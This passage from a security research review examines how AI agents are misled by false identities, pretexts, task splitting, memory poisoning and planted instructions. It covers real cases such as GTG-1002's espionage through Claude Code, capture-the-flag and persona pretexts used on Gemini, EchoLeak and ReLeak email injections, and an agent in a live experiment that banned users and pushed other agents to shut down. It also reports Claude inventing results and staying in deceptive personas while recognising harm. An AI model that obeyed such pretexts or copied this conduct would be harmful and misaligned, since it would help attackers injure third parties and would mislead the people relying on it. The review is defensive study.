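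These falsehoods outlast the session because the agent stores them outside the conversation. An agent might read a planted sentence on Monday and save it as a note. When a different request causes the agent to retrieve the note on Thursday, nothing in the conversation shows that it came from a stranger. Banning the stranger's account on Tuesday would not have removed the note. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could edit their own instruction files, which the software reloaded at every turn. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker without access to the storage may still be able to plant a false memory through ordinary conversation.

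Ordinary record-keeping can make a doubtful claim look reliable without any attacker. Hu had five models compress notes that contained a claim of authorisation marked as unverified. Between 36% and 90% of the compressed notes, depending on the model, kept the claim but lost the fact that nobody had verified it. When Hu passed such notes through a summariser and a memory compressor to three monitors, approval of risky actions rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%. However, one monitor refused every legitimate request while the "unverified" label was present. Telling monitors to reject unverified claims worked for some models, but others remained vulnerable or refused too much. Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim, so that a summary can't drop it.

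Tools and skills can also change after someone has approved them. Baek and colleagues describe components that are harmless when a user installs them and turn malicious later, so a review at installation would miss the change.

### Gradual shift over many turns

In a gradual shift, each message asks for slightly more than the last, until the agent does something it would have refused at the start. A user might begin with questions about how scans work, move on to a practice network, and then give the agent an address to scan without explaining it. The agent mistakes the new request for a normal continuation of work it has already accepted. This method defeats classifiers that judge each message alone, and it can exploit a model's tendency to relax its own limits, which Anthropic's reviewers sometimes saw in Mythos 5.1.

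Sun and colleagues distinguish a gradual shift from task splitting, which it resembles. A gradual shift usually ends in a request or an answer that is harmful by itself, so a check on the final step may catch it. A split task may never produce a forbidden answer, because the harm appears only when someone combines the pieces.

Brown and colleagues tested one gradual attack. It raised the share of harmful questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered correctly from 15% to 53%, but raised GPT-5's share only from 1% to 13%. GPT-5 was much more vulnerable to task splitting, the best version of which raised its share to 51%, although these results come from a single benchmark of 50 questions. The shift can also continue across sessions. Baek and colleagues note that an agent that keeps retrieving a false belief may come to rely on it more.

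### Which safeguard could notice each falsehood

A safeguard needs information from outside the conversation to detect most of these falsehoods. Even when the right person approves an action, *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) requires a proof tied to the principal, the request, the context and the policy. If the proof doesn't name the principal, someone else can reuse it, and if it doesn't name the request, it can authorise an action that nobody intended. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, adds that permission can lapse during a long task, and that a user with permission to read two datasets may not be allowed to see what the datasets reveal together.

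Even genuine permission doesn't establish what the user intends. A consultant with a real contract, for example, could still misuse the results of his scan. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) objects to the word "verified" because a check made just before an action relies on only an estimate of what the user wants.

Researchers have tested some classes more than others. Baek and colleagues found that most of the evidence in 22 studies with public materials concerned prompt injection, jailbreaks, memory poisoning and attacks through tools. Less of it concerned human approval and compromises that last across sessions.

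| Class | Safeguard it defeats | Layer that could notice | Information that layer would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| False identity or role | Training that takes the requester's role into account | Identity checks when someone opens or uses an account | Proof of identity or employment from outside the conversation |
| False authorisation | Training to act only with consent, and monitors that read the same claim | A permission check outside the model, just before the action | A current record from whoever can grant permission, naming the requester and the action |
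| False setting | Training and classifiers that allow exercises and research | The harness and network controls | Who owns the target, and whether it is connected to real systems |
| Task splitting | Any check on one request at a time | Account monitoring, across accounts where possible | Which requests belong to the same person, and how he uses the answers |
| False provenance | The ranking of instructions | The harness, together with a probe inside the model | The true source of each passage, and the source the model assigns to it |
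| Corruption of lasting context | Classifiers that read only the current conversation | The memory store, and the software that installs tools and skills | Who wrote each entry, when it changed, and whether anyone verified it |
| Gradual shift over many turns | Training to refuse, and classifiers that judge each message alone | A classifier that reads the whole conversation | The original task and its limits, and the full history since then |

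## How have state-backed groups and criminals used false context?

In the best-documented real attacks, users deceived the agents they were using. They had their own accounts or stolen access to someone else's, and they typed the instructions themselves. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic and Google, which can examine what people told Claude and Gemini.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as Chinese state-sponsored. (GTG stands for "generative threat group", the company's label for people it finds abusing AI.) The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

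The group had built a framework around Claude Code. In it, Claude acted as a coordinator that split each attack into technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to other instances of Claude. The framework connected these instances to standard security-testing tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to tools. Most of the tools were open source, and the group mainly wrote code to make them work together.

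A human operator began each campaign by entering a target. According to Anthropic, role-play was the key to then getting Claude to take part. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. They thus gave a false identity and falsely implied that they had authorisation, since a client normally orders a defensive test.

Besides using the pretext of security testing, the attackers split the operation into separate tasks. Each instance received its task as a routine technical request, with no mention of the larger operation. The pretext and the splitting probably reinforced each other. Trying a list of passwords on a server looks suspicious even as a separate task, but security testers do it too, so the pretext explains it. An instance that sees one server is also more likely to believe the pretext than one that sees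 thirty unrelated victims.

Claude explored several targets' systems in parallel and kept a separate record for each. It looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested the code and reported the results to a human. Once it had approval, it broke in, collected passwords and certificates, worked out which systems they opened, and moved further into the network. At one technology company it searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value. It documented everything as it went, which let the group resume a campaign after a break or pass it to another operator. Anthropic has evidence that the group later handed its access to other teams.

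Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the volume, pace and pattern of the requests. At their peak, requests arrived several times a second, much faster than anyone could type. Humans made the main decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from exploring a system to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords to get further into a system, and decided which data to take.

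In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a human spent five to twenty minutes on the review. The human accounted for at most about 14% of the time in either case, which roughly fits the estimate. These figures exclude the work of building the framework. Share of labour is also a poor measure of control, because a person who needs only ten minutes to decide whether to attack a government agency has still made the decision.

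The pretext also fits some of this work better than the rest. A genuine tester scans networks and tries exploits, but has little reason to rank a client's secrets by their value to an intelligence service. The instances that sorted the data may have had too little context to detect the mismatch, or they may have had enough and continued anyway. The first problem would require a safeguard with access to more of the operation than any one instance had, while the second would require a model that makes better use of the context it has. Anthropic hasn't published the conversations, so outsiders can't tell which it was.

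Claude also misled the attackers by often overstating its findings and sometimes making them up. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But nobody designed this obstacle as a safeguard, and a more accurate model would weaken it.

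The model accepted the pretext for long enough that the group could launch its campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company spent the next ten days mapping the operation. It doesn't say how long the group had been active before it was detected, so it is hard to judge how well the monitoring worked.

Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and added the pattern to its broader safety controls. It also began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early and developing better ways to investigate large operations spread over many accounts. Anthropic says it releases models that people can misuse like this because defenders need the same abilities. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the campaign.

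### Contestants and students

*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a report by Google's threat intelligence group, describes the clearest published case of a pretext changing a model's answer. A user whom Google links to China asked Gemini to identify weaknesses on an already compromised system. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The user then said he was taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking competition, and Gemini gave him information he could use to exploit the system.

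He seems to have learned from this. Google says he kept using the competition story, a false setting, over several weeks to get help with phishing, exploiting software and developing web shells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a server remotely.

The case is persuasive because Google reports both the refusal and the later success, but it is only one comparison. Models can answer the same question differently each time, and the reframed request may have differed from the first in more than the story. The user's later behaviour is some evidence that the story helped, since he would otherwise have had little reason to repeat it for weeks.

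Google points out that the same questions would have been harmless coming from a real contestant. It disabled the user's accounts and other assets, then strengthened its classifiers and the model to refuse this kind of help. Google doesn't explain how they now distinguish an attacker from a contestant. If they still can't, they presumably refuse some real contestants too.

An Iranian state-sponsored group, which Google calls TEMP.Zagros and others call MuddyWater, ran into safety responses while using Gemini to research custom malware. Its members then claimed to be students working on a final university project, or to be writing a paper on cybersecurity. Google presents these claims as attempts to get past the safeguards but doesn't say which answers the group got with each one, so the case is weaker evidence than the competition story.

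The same group exposed itself when it asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the real address of its control server and the encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign. An attacker can easily invent an occupation, but to get useful technical help he may have to supply some accurate context, such as the program he wants debugged. The developer can use that context even if the model accepts his false story.

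### Expert personas and the missing baseline

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes how APT31, a group based in China, gave Gemini the persona of a cybersecurity expert and invented a scenario in which the user was a security researcher trying out a testing tool. The group then had the model analyse attack techniques and test results involving specific US targets. Google observes that this blurs the distinction between a routine security assessment and reconnaissance for an attack.

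The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a similar case. A group called UNC2814, which appears in its discussion of actors linked to China and North Korea, told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or an expert in compiled programs. The group was looking for vulnerabilities in router software and in programs that use a particular file-transfer protocol. Google calls the method "persona-driven jailbreaking".

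These cases include both claims about the user, such as "I am a security researcher", which can be false, and instructions about how the model should answer, such as "Act as a security auditor". Many honest users write such instructions because they hope for a more expert reply, and a spy may do so for the same reason.

It isn't clear that the persona defeated a safeguard. To establish that, Google would have to show that Gemini refused a request without the persona and accepted it with the persona. Google reports such a refusal in the competition case. For APT31, it says only that the activities of several groups, taken together, triggered safety responses. It doesn't mention an earlier refusal in its account of UNC2814's persona. Gemini might have helped with the router software anyway, since legitimate researchers study the same devices. If so, the persona bypassed nothing, and training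 the model to distrust personas would cause more false refusals without stopping the attacker.

Google has some reason to withhold details. Its investigators can see more of an account than they publish, possibly including refusals, and publishing failed requests next to successful ones would help future attackers. But the company could report how often requests failed without a persona and how often they succeeded with one, while keeping the text of both private.

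UNC795, another group based in China, used Gemini several days a week to fix its code and do research. Google says the model did not comply when the group tried to create capabilities that Google's policies forbid, but the group still got regular help with ordinary programming. Google doesn't describe the group using any pretext.

Attackers can also build a pretext into software. PROMPTSPY is Android malware that sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and receives instructions about where to tap. According to Google, its built-in prompt first gives the model a harmless persona to get past the safety filters, then presents the task as a geometry problem. The program sends this prompt each time, so no human has to maintain the pretext.

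Other malware uses prompts that contain no cover story. HONESTCUE asks Gemini for program code, and Google thinks people would be unlikely to recognise the prompt as malicious without knowing about the malware that sends it. PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian government-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine, asked Qwen, an openly available Chinese model, for commands to collect system information and copy documents. A system administrator might ask for the same commands. As with task splitting, the attacker left out the fact that made the request harmful, which was that the computer belonged to someone else.

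Google also reports that the Iranian group APT42 used Gemini to help write pretexts for deceiving people. The group gave the model a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the target to respond. A safeguard against this has to recognise that the user intends to deceive a third party, which is a different problem from checking what users say about themselves.

### Which of Anthropic's later cases involved a lie?

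Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones, so they are not a sample of ordinary misuse. In the main cyber cases, Anthropic doesn't describe the attackers using a trick like the one that worked for GTG-1002.

| Case | Who was involved | What they used Claude for | False or withheld context that Anthropic describes |
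|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian espionage group | Intrusions, phishing and malware | None |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal collective | Data theft and extortion | None |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them students | Espionage and vulnerability research | None |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminal | Intrusions and theft of access to AI models | None told to its own agents |
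| GTG-50029 | French-speaking hacktivist | Attacks on political parties and media | No pretext, but stolen access disguised whose traffic it was |
| GTG-30006 | Iranian developer of surveillance tools | Malware and phishing pages | Task splitting |
| GTG-87001 | Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Hidden purpose and task splitting |
| GTG-17001 | China-based user, probably linked to the defence industry | Design documents for an anti-torpedo system | A claim to be a US defence manufacturer |
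| GTG-15001 | China-based app studio | Fake partners on dating apps | Standing instructions that looked like ordinary role-play |

Anthropic says its attribution of GTG-20006, the Russian operation, is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known espionage group. The investigators found more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and companies that make military drones. The group's agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and kept modifying it until the products no longer did. The humans stepped in mainly to edit the skill files that directed this work. A cover story in those files would have reached Claude at the start of every task, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the files contained one.

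The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates broke into companies, stole customer data and threatened to publish it. In one operation they took sign-in tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic again describes the attack in detail but does not mention any pretext the attackers gave the AI.

The report doesn't make clear whether the attackers lied to Claude. They may have done so, and Anthropic may have left it out because the report concentrates on their techniques and victims. Or Claude may have helped without being given a cover story, for example because a request to make sense of an unfamiliar network looks like ordinary technical work. Better identity checks would help more in the first case, and better recognition of harmful activity would help more in the second.

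All of these cyber cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, and says their safeguards greatly reduce what an attacker can do with them. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Fable 5 only came out in June and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

Two details suggest that even a reliable check on users' backgrounds would not stop every attacker. One attacker in the ShinyHunters cases claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws, from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. If so, he could have produced a genuine record as a security researcher. Two members of GTG-10007 were undergraduates in computing, and one had interned at a security company. They could have truthfully said they were students, a claim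 the Iranian group used as a pretext.

### Hiding the purpose of the work

The September report's best comparison between open and disguised requests is the case of GTG-30006. When this user asked directly for something plainly malicious, Claude refused nine times out of ten. He also split his projects into web-development requests that each looked benign, and Anthropic says its safeguards performed less consistently when he spread the work over later, smaller sessions. The results included fake login pages and spyware that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots. He worked through free accounts in 16 one-person organisations, which would have made his history harder to piece together.

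The comparison involves the same user with much the same goals, so it supports the laboratory findings on task splitting better than most cases do. But Anthropic gives no success rate for the split requests, so it is unclear how much splitting them helped.

The engineers in Yemen were working on a guided rocket and two missile programmes, and used Claude Code instead of human programmers to write steering and stabilisation software. They concealed what the software was for and divided the work so that no session revealed the whole purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the engineers had also built simulation tools that didn't depend on Claude.

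Software that stabilises a flying vehicle has many peaceful uses, so leaving out the word "missile" can be enough to hide a military purpose. The user tracked as GTG-17001 had a less convincing pretext, posing as a manufacturer in the US defence sector while having Claude write a Chinese-language specification aimed at a Chinese defence company. A model might have detected the mismatch. Anthropic doesn't say whether the claim affected Claude's answers, so this is another pretext whose effect can't be measured against a baseline.

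Some users reworded their requests after Claude objected but still asked for the same thing. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to manage a radio station's propaganda, including a system that scored staff articles for their politics. When Claude flagged the political weighting, he renamed it in neutral terms and kept the scoring. The people behind an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording for the same capability. If this happened within one conversation, Claude had already seen the real purpose and could have detected the change without outside information by holding on to its earlier conclusion.

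In one biology case, a reseller's platform gave researchers access to Claude in places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developer had Claude write code that got around its own safeguards by sending biology questions to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. The developer described this as an improvement for users that would fix excessive refusals, which many honest customers also complain about. Anthropic says it doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

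In the dating-app operation, GTG-15001, a studio used standing instructions to make Claude play romantic partners on more than 20 apps, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas, which had talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio also hired real people for video calls to reassure suspicious customers.

The standing instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, where the customer knows that the partner is artificial. Nothing in an individual exchange revealed that the customers were paying under a false impression. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the conversations Anthropic sampled. In a small number, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still stayed in character, including with people who disclosed serious illness or acute distress. The false setting therefore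 explains most of the failure, but not these conversations. The instructions also told the personas never to admit that they were automated, which might have been a warning sign.

In other cases in the report, the context users gave Claude was true or close to it. A Russian buyer had Claude write briefings for his director that openly described his purchases as a way around European trade controls. Officials linked to a Chinese security bureau told Claude to play an intelligence analyst serving the state and used it for daily reports on dissidents. Among the Chinese cases, Claude refused one request but complied after further prompting, and in another case it complied over many sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards performed unevenly. Better checks on context would have helped little in these cases, because Claude already had the relevant facts.

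### What 832 banned accounts can and can't reveal

Individual cases don't show how common any of this is. The largest study so far is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which Anthropic published in June. It covers 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic produced a summary of each user's activities, and the researchers matched those activities to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations.

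Most of the users in the study wanted help with preparation. About 67% (560 of 832) used Claude to develop malware, and only 6.5% (54) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Claude did this routinely for GTG-1002, so that campaign was unusual among the misuse that Anthropic caught. Using an agent was common, since 80% of the users worked with Claude Code.

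The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although its 30 techniques were comparable to those of many medium-risk users. Guru and colleagues attribute its higher score to how its framework chained the techniques together with little human help.

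How the risk score is calculated matters for false context. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any factor is zero. Guru and colleagues add the components of their score instead, partly because an inexperienced user with no bad intent might still get an agent to produce a dangerous exploit, and they want the score to reflect that.

Averaging the risk factors instead of multiplying them also helps when users lie. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user's apparent intent, the model's contribution and the possible impact are each scored from 0 to 1. A convincing pretext reduces apparent intent to 0, while the other two stay at 0.9 and 0.8. Multiplying the scores gives a risk of 0, but averaging them gives about 0.57, so the account still attracts attention because of what the agent did, whatever the user claimed. The drawback is that an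 honest security tester doing the same work also gets 0.57, so reviewers can use the score to decide which accounts to examine, but not which to ban.

The rise in risk scores is hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to it. They also studied only some of the accounts that Anthropic banned, and chose ones with enough detail to classify, which may favour long or careless operations. Anthropic's own staff scored the cases. The scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack would succeed.

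A more basic gap is that the study doesn't count pretexts. It records what users asked Claude to do, but not how many lied about who they were, how many divided their tasks, or how many simply asked. Anthropic could presumably count these from its records. It would be especially useful to know how often a pretext succeeded after a refusal, because much of the current evidence for that pattern is one Google account of a competition pretext.

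### How far to trust the companies' accounts

The companies that report these cases also sell the models. A dramatic report advertises a model's power and the company's vigilance, but one that makes the safeguards look weak could put off customers and attract regulators. These motives don't prove that a report is wrong, and Anthropic and Google both include unflattering facts, such as harmful requests that their models fulfilled. But the companies choose which cases to publish and which parts of the conversations to quote, and nobody outside can check their choices.

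The published cases are also skewed because a company can only report deceptions it eventually discovered. If a pretext was good enough that neither the model nor the monitors ever flagged it, the company still counts the user as an honest customer. The published cases may therefore make attackers look clumsier, and monitoring more effective, than they are.

GTG-1002 is particularly hard to verify. Anthropic names no victims and publishes no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other security teams could compare with their own records. It attributes the campaign to the Chinese state without setting out the evidence. In its September report, Anthropic more cautiously calls the November case a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". There are legitimate reasons to withhold information, including the victims' privacy and the risk of revealing how the company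 detects abuse, but outsiders still can't check the attribution.

Later reports give more detail. Anthropic lists technical indicators for several of the September cases and often states how confident it is. For example, it has only low confidence that a user who tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security, and it says it can't attribute the anti-torpedo work to a specific organisation. Attribution matters less for designing safeguards than for diplomacy, because a false claim to be a security firm works the same way whoever makes it.

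Another problem with relying on transcripts is that both the agent and its users may overstate what they achieved. Claude reported successes to GTG-1002 that it had invented. The ShinyHunters affiliates claimed that they could remotely control the charging of electric cars in the homes of an energy company's customers, and investigators who read such a claim in a log still have to find out whether it is true. This is a reason to give more weight to the handful of intrusions that Anthropic says it validated than to anything the agent or its users said about their achievements.

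Outside evidence supports the accounts of some operations. Anthropic notes that Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on the method GTG-20006 used to attack hotel guests through their WiFi. Ukraine's computer emergency team reported the PROMPTSTEAL malware under another name, and the security company ESET was the first to identify PROMPTSPY. Microsoft's report corroborates what happened to GTG-20006's victims, but it can't confirm what the attackers told Claude, because only Anthropic and the attackers have those conversations.

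PROMPTSPY is malware with a built-in prompt, so anyone who obtains a copy can read the persona it gives to Gemini. A researcher could send the same request with and without the persona to see whether it makes a difference. This would supply the baseline that the reports on human users mostly lack, although Gemini may have changed since the attackers wrote the prompt.

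## What happens when attackers plant instructions in someone else's agent?

The spies and criminals who lied to Claude and Gemini were the agents' own users, but in an indirect prompt injection the user is usually the victim. Security researchers have demonstrated such attacks on products from Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies. There is much less public evidence of criminals carrying them out successfully. In two well-documented attacks on users of Claude Code in late 2026, the attackers altered the software around the model and didn't need to deceive the model.

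### Flaws that researchers demonstrated in office assistants

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. When a user asks a question, it searches the emails and files that the user can read. Anyone who knows an employee's email address can therefore send text that Copilot can read.

In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot leak confidential data. They called the flaw EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the employee who received the email didn't have to open it or click on anything. When he later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it retrieved the email along with his real documents and followed the email's instructions. Its answer contained confidential details in a form that his software automatically sent to the attacker's server.

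Microsoft had three safeguards against this, but each had a gap. Its injection classifier missed the email because the text read like a normal request to the employee. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers recognised only some ways of writing a link. A browser rule blocked content from unapproved addresses, but one approved address belonged to a Microsoft service that could fetch material from elsewhere. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published it in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

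Willison writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that EchoLeak resembled attacks researchers had already found in a dozen other products. He attributes them to the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and some way to send data out. An email assistant needs the first two to be useful, so the easiest fix is to block the ways data can get out.

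Closing these routes one at a time has not been enough. The same team, now part of Cato Networks, found three more, which Simonovich (2026) disclosed in December in *ReLeak*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes them. In the first, the Bing search engine passed on data that Copilot had put in its answer. In the second, Microsoft's background software passed on data in documents Copilot had created. The third was the sandbox in which Copilot runs code, although Microsoft's documentation said that it blocked outgoing traffic. The researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious emails, and criminals could presumably do the same.

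Copilot had rejected a direct order, but it followed one that the email presented as "a routine business requirement", in the words of Cato's report (quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*). Microsoft's defences stopped the crude attempt but not the one that gave Copilot a false account of what the user's task involved.

The researchers reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. Microsoft patched one on 17 September and the other two on 11 and 15 November, so those two remained unpatched for at least 83 days after Microsoft learned of them. Cato knows of no affected customers, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence because an employee would probably not have noticed the theft. Microsoft's own logs would be better evidence. Cato sells security products for AI and benefits from alarming findings, although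 Microsoft's patches support its claim that the flaws were real.

Other demonstrations reached data by different routes:

- SearchLeak, which researchers at Varonis found in Copilot's enterprise version, required the victim to click a link. The link made Copilot search his mailbox or stored files, and Bing again carried the results out. Microsoft has fixed it, according to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*.
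- Manus, an agent that users can connect to Gmail, recognised hidden instructions in an email and warned its owner. When the researchers at Salt Labs disguised the instructions, Manus ran their code first and gave the warning afterwards. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that this flaw, too, now has a patch.
- ChatGPT runs code for each account in a separate container, but Check Point found that all the containers could leave text in the same internal service. In its demonstration, email from a victim's connected Gmail account reached the attacker's session within a single reply. OpenAI has closed this path, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*.

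Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July, including cases involving Claude for Chrome and poisoned memory. These findings show that the companies shipped agents with these weaknesses, but not how often criminals found them first.

### Real attacks on people who use coding assistants

One attack found in use did target the model. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the firm Forever Security found a file named AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's machine. Coding agents treat files with this name as standing instructions for a project. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes but included instructions to install a malicious package and send out session tokens, which keep a user signed in to a service. Coding agents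 often have permission to do both.

Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did any meaningful damage. The firm couldn't establish how the file got there, but suspects that a compromised website made the browser save it. The evidence from real use comes from one machine and one firm, although the researchers reproduced the attack with Codex and Claude Code.

The researchers concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because their agents read such files by design. Forever Security instead advises people not to start agents in the Downloads folder, to read any instruction file they didn't write, and to leave approval prompts and sandboxes on. This design also makes false provenance harder to detect, because the detector that Edelman and colleagues built relies on the harness's record of where text came from, and here the harness presents a stranger's file as project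 instructions.

A more widely reported attack also involved a file in a project folder but worked differently. On 16 November 2026, Google published findings on MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, a suspected North Korean group also known as UNC1069 and MASAN, according to Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026). The group targeted cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. It first used fake recruiters with AI-generated photos to lure people to bogus meeting sites, where the victims ran supposed diagnostic scripts that let the attackers in.

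The attackers then moved into the victims' internal code repositories and changed the settings files for Claude Code. Google, quoted in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, said that launching the program "would automatically trigger the download" of a backdoor called SOMBERMEME. KIberblick's *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (2026) reports that a developer only had to fetch the repository and open Claude Code in it. The attackers also created access tokens and named them after Microsoft Copilot, presumably so that anyone who reviewed the list would think they belonged to a legitimate tool. Help Net Security gives no figure for what the group stole.

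Nothing in this account suggests that the attackers misled the model. They used the program's start-up functions, which act on the settings file regardless of how the model would interpret it. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports Google's view that the campaign marks an evolution in North Korea's use of generative AI as a weapon. The generated photos fit that view, but the backdoor applied an older technique to a new program.

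Hackers linked to North Korea had already used the trick with VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked Hackers Target Developers via Malicious VS Code Projects* (2026) describes a campaign in which fake job assessments led developers to open projects whose settings made the editor run malware. This didn't require a decision by a model, though VS Code did ask whether the developer trusted the project's author. A similar campaign in April and May 2026 sent more than 250 emails to developers at almost 100 organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto* notes that Cursor, an AI code editor, ran the malware without asking.

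The two kinds of attack need different defences. Better training or an injection classifier may help if a file misleads the model, but neither would have stopped MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, because the download didn't depend on the model's judgement. A company could instead treat the settings file as executable code, by requiring a second person to review changes to it and having the program ask before it runs anything the file specifies. That prompt might still have failed, though, since employees would normally trust their employer's repository.

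Attackers can also tamper with an agent's software before it reaches the user. On 29 October 2026, a malicious version of the Claude Code extension appeared on Open VSX, a marketplace for editor extensions that Cursor and other editors use. Cursor said the version was available in its own marketplace for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 of its users, whom it planned to contact (Help Net Security, *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*, 2026).

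The extension added the attacker's key to the user's machine, which could let him log in remotely, but only if the machine accepted such connections. Cursor says the extension lacked the administrator rights to turn on remote login for most Mac and Windows users. The extension also sent him the names of stored passwords and access keys, though not their values.

OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that the attackers altered only the extension's main script and left the Claude Code program inside it unchanged. As with MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, the model had no opportunity to refuse. An Anthropic employee owned the marketplace listing, but OpenSourceMalware didn't know whether the attackers had compromised him or some other part of the publishing process.

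| Attack | What the outsider changed | What carried out the harmful step | Could a more careful model have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File in the Downloads folder | Instructions that the agent reads | The model, through its tools | Yes |
| MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE | Claude Code's settings | The program, at start-up | No |
| Open VSX extension | The extension's code | The extension, when the editor loaded it | No |

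### Planted text on the web

Attackers have also targeted agents that browse the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The hidden text is good evidence of attempts, but it doesn't show that any agent paid. Attempts may become more common, since *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect prompt injection.

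Established companies may also plant instructions in other people's agents. Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts requesting local data and the agents' operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company did this as an anti-abuse measure and says it will stop. Cloud providers have good reason to look for abusive agents, but if an honest customer's agent had complied, it would have disclosed its user's data without asking.

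### How outsiders took over agents in a live experiment

The agents in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants, and had unrestricted use of the command line. The most serious takeovers that Shapira and colleagues report involved an agent called Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model. The same attacks might have had different results against Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind two of the other agents.

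In one case, a researcher who didn't own Ash suggested that they write a "constitution" for the chat server that Ash helped to run. Ash agreed and saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which agents were to behave in special ways. When the researcher reminded Ash of one, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people on it from the server, including another researcher. Ash also shared the document with other agents without being asked.

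Ash had agreed to the original rules, but its memory contained only a link to the document, so the outsider could replace the rules without Ash's agreement. Recording who wrote each memory entry might not have helped, because Ash itself had saved the link. Saving a fixed copy would have protected Ash from the later changes, although Ash could still have agreed to bad rules at the start.

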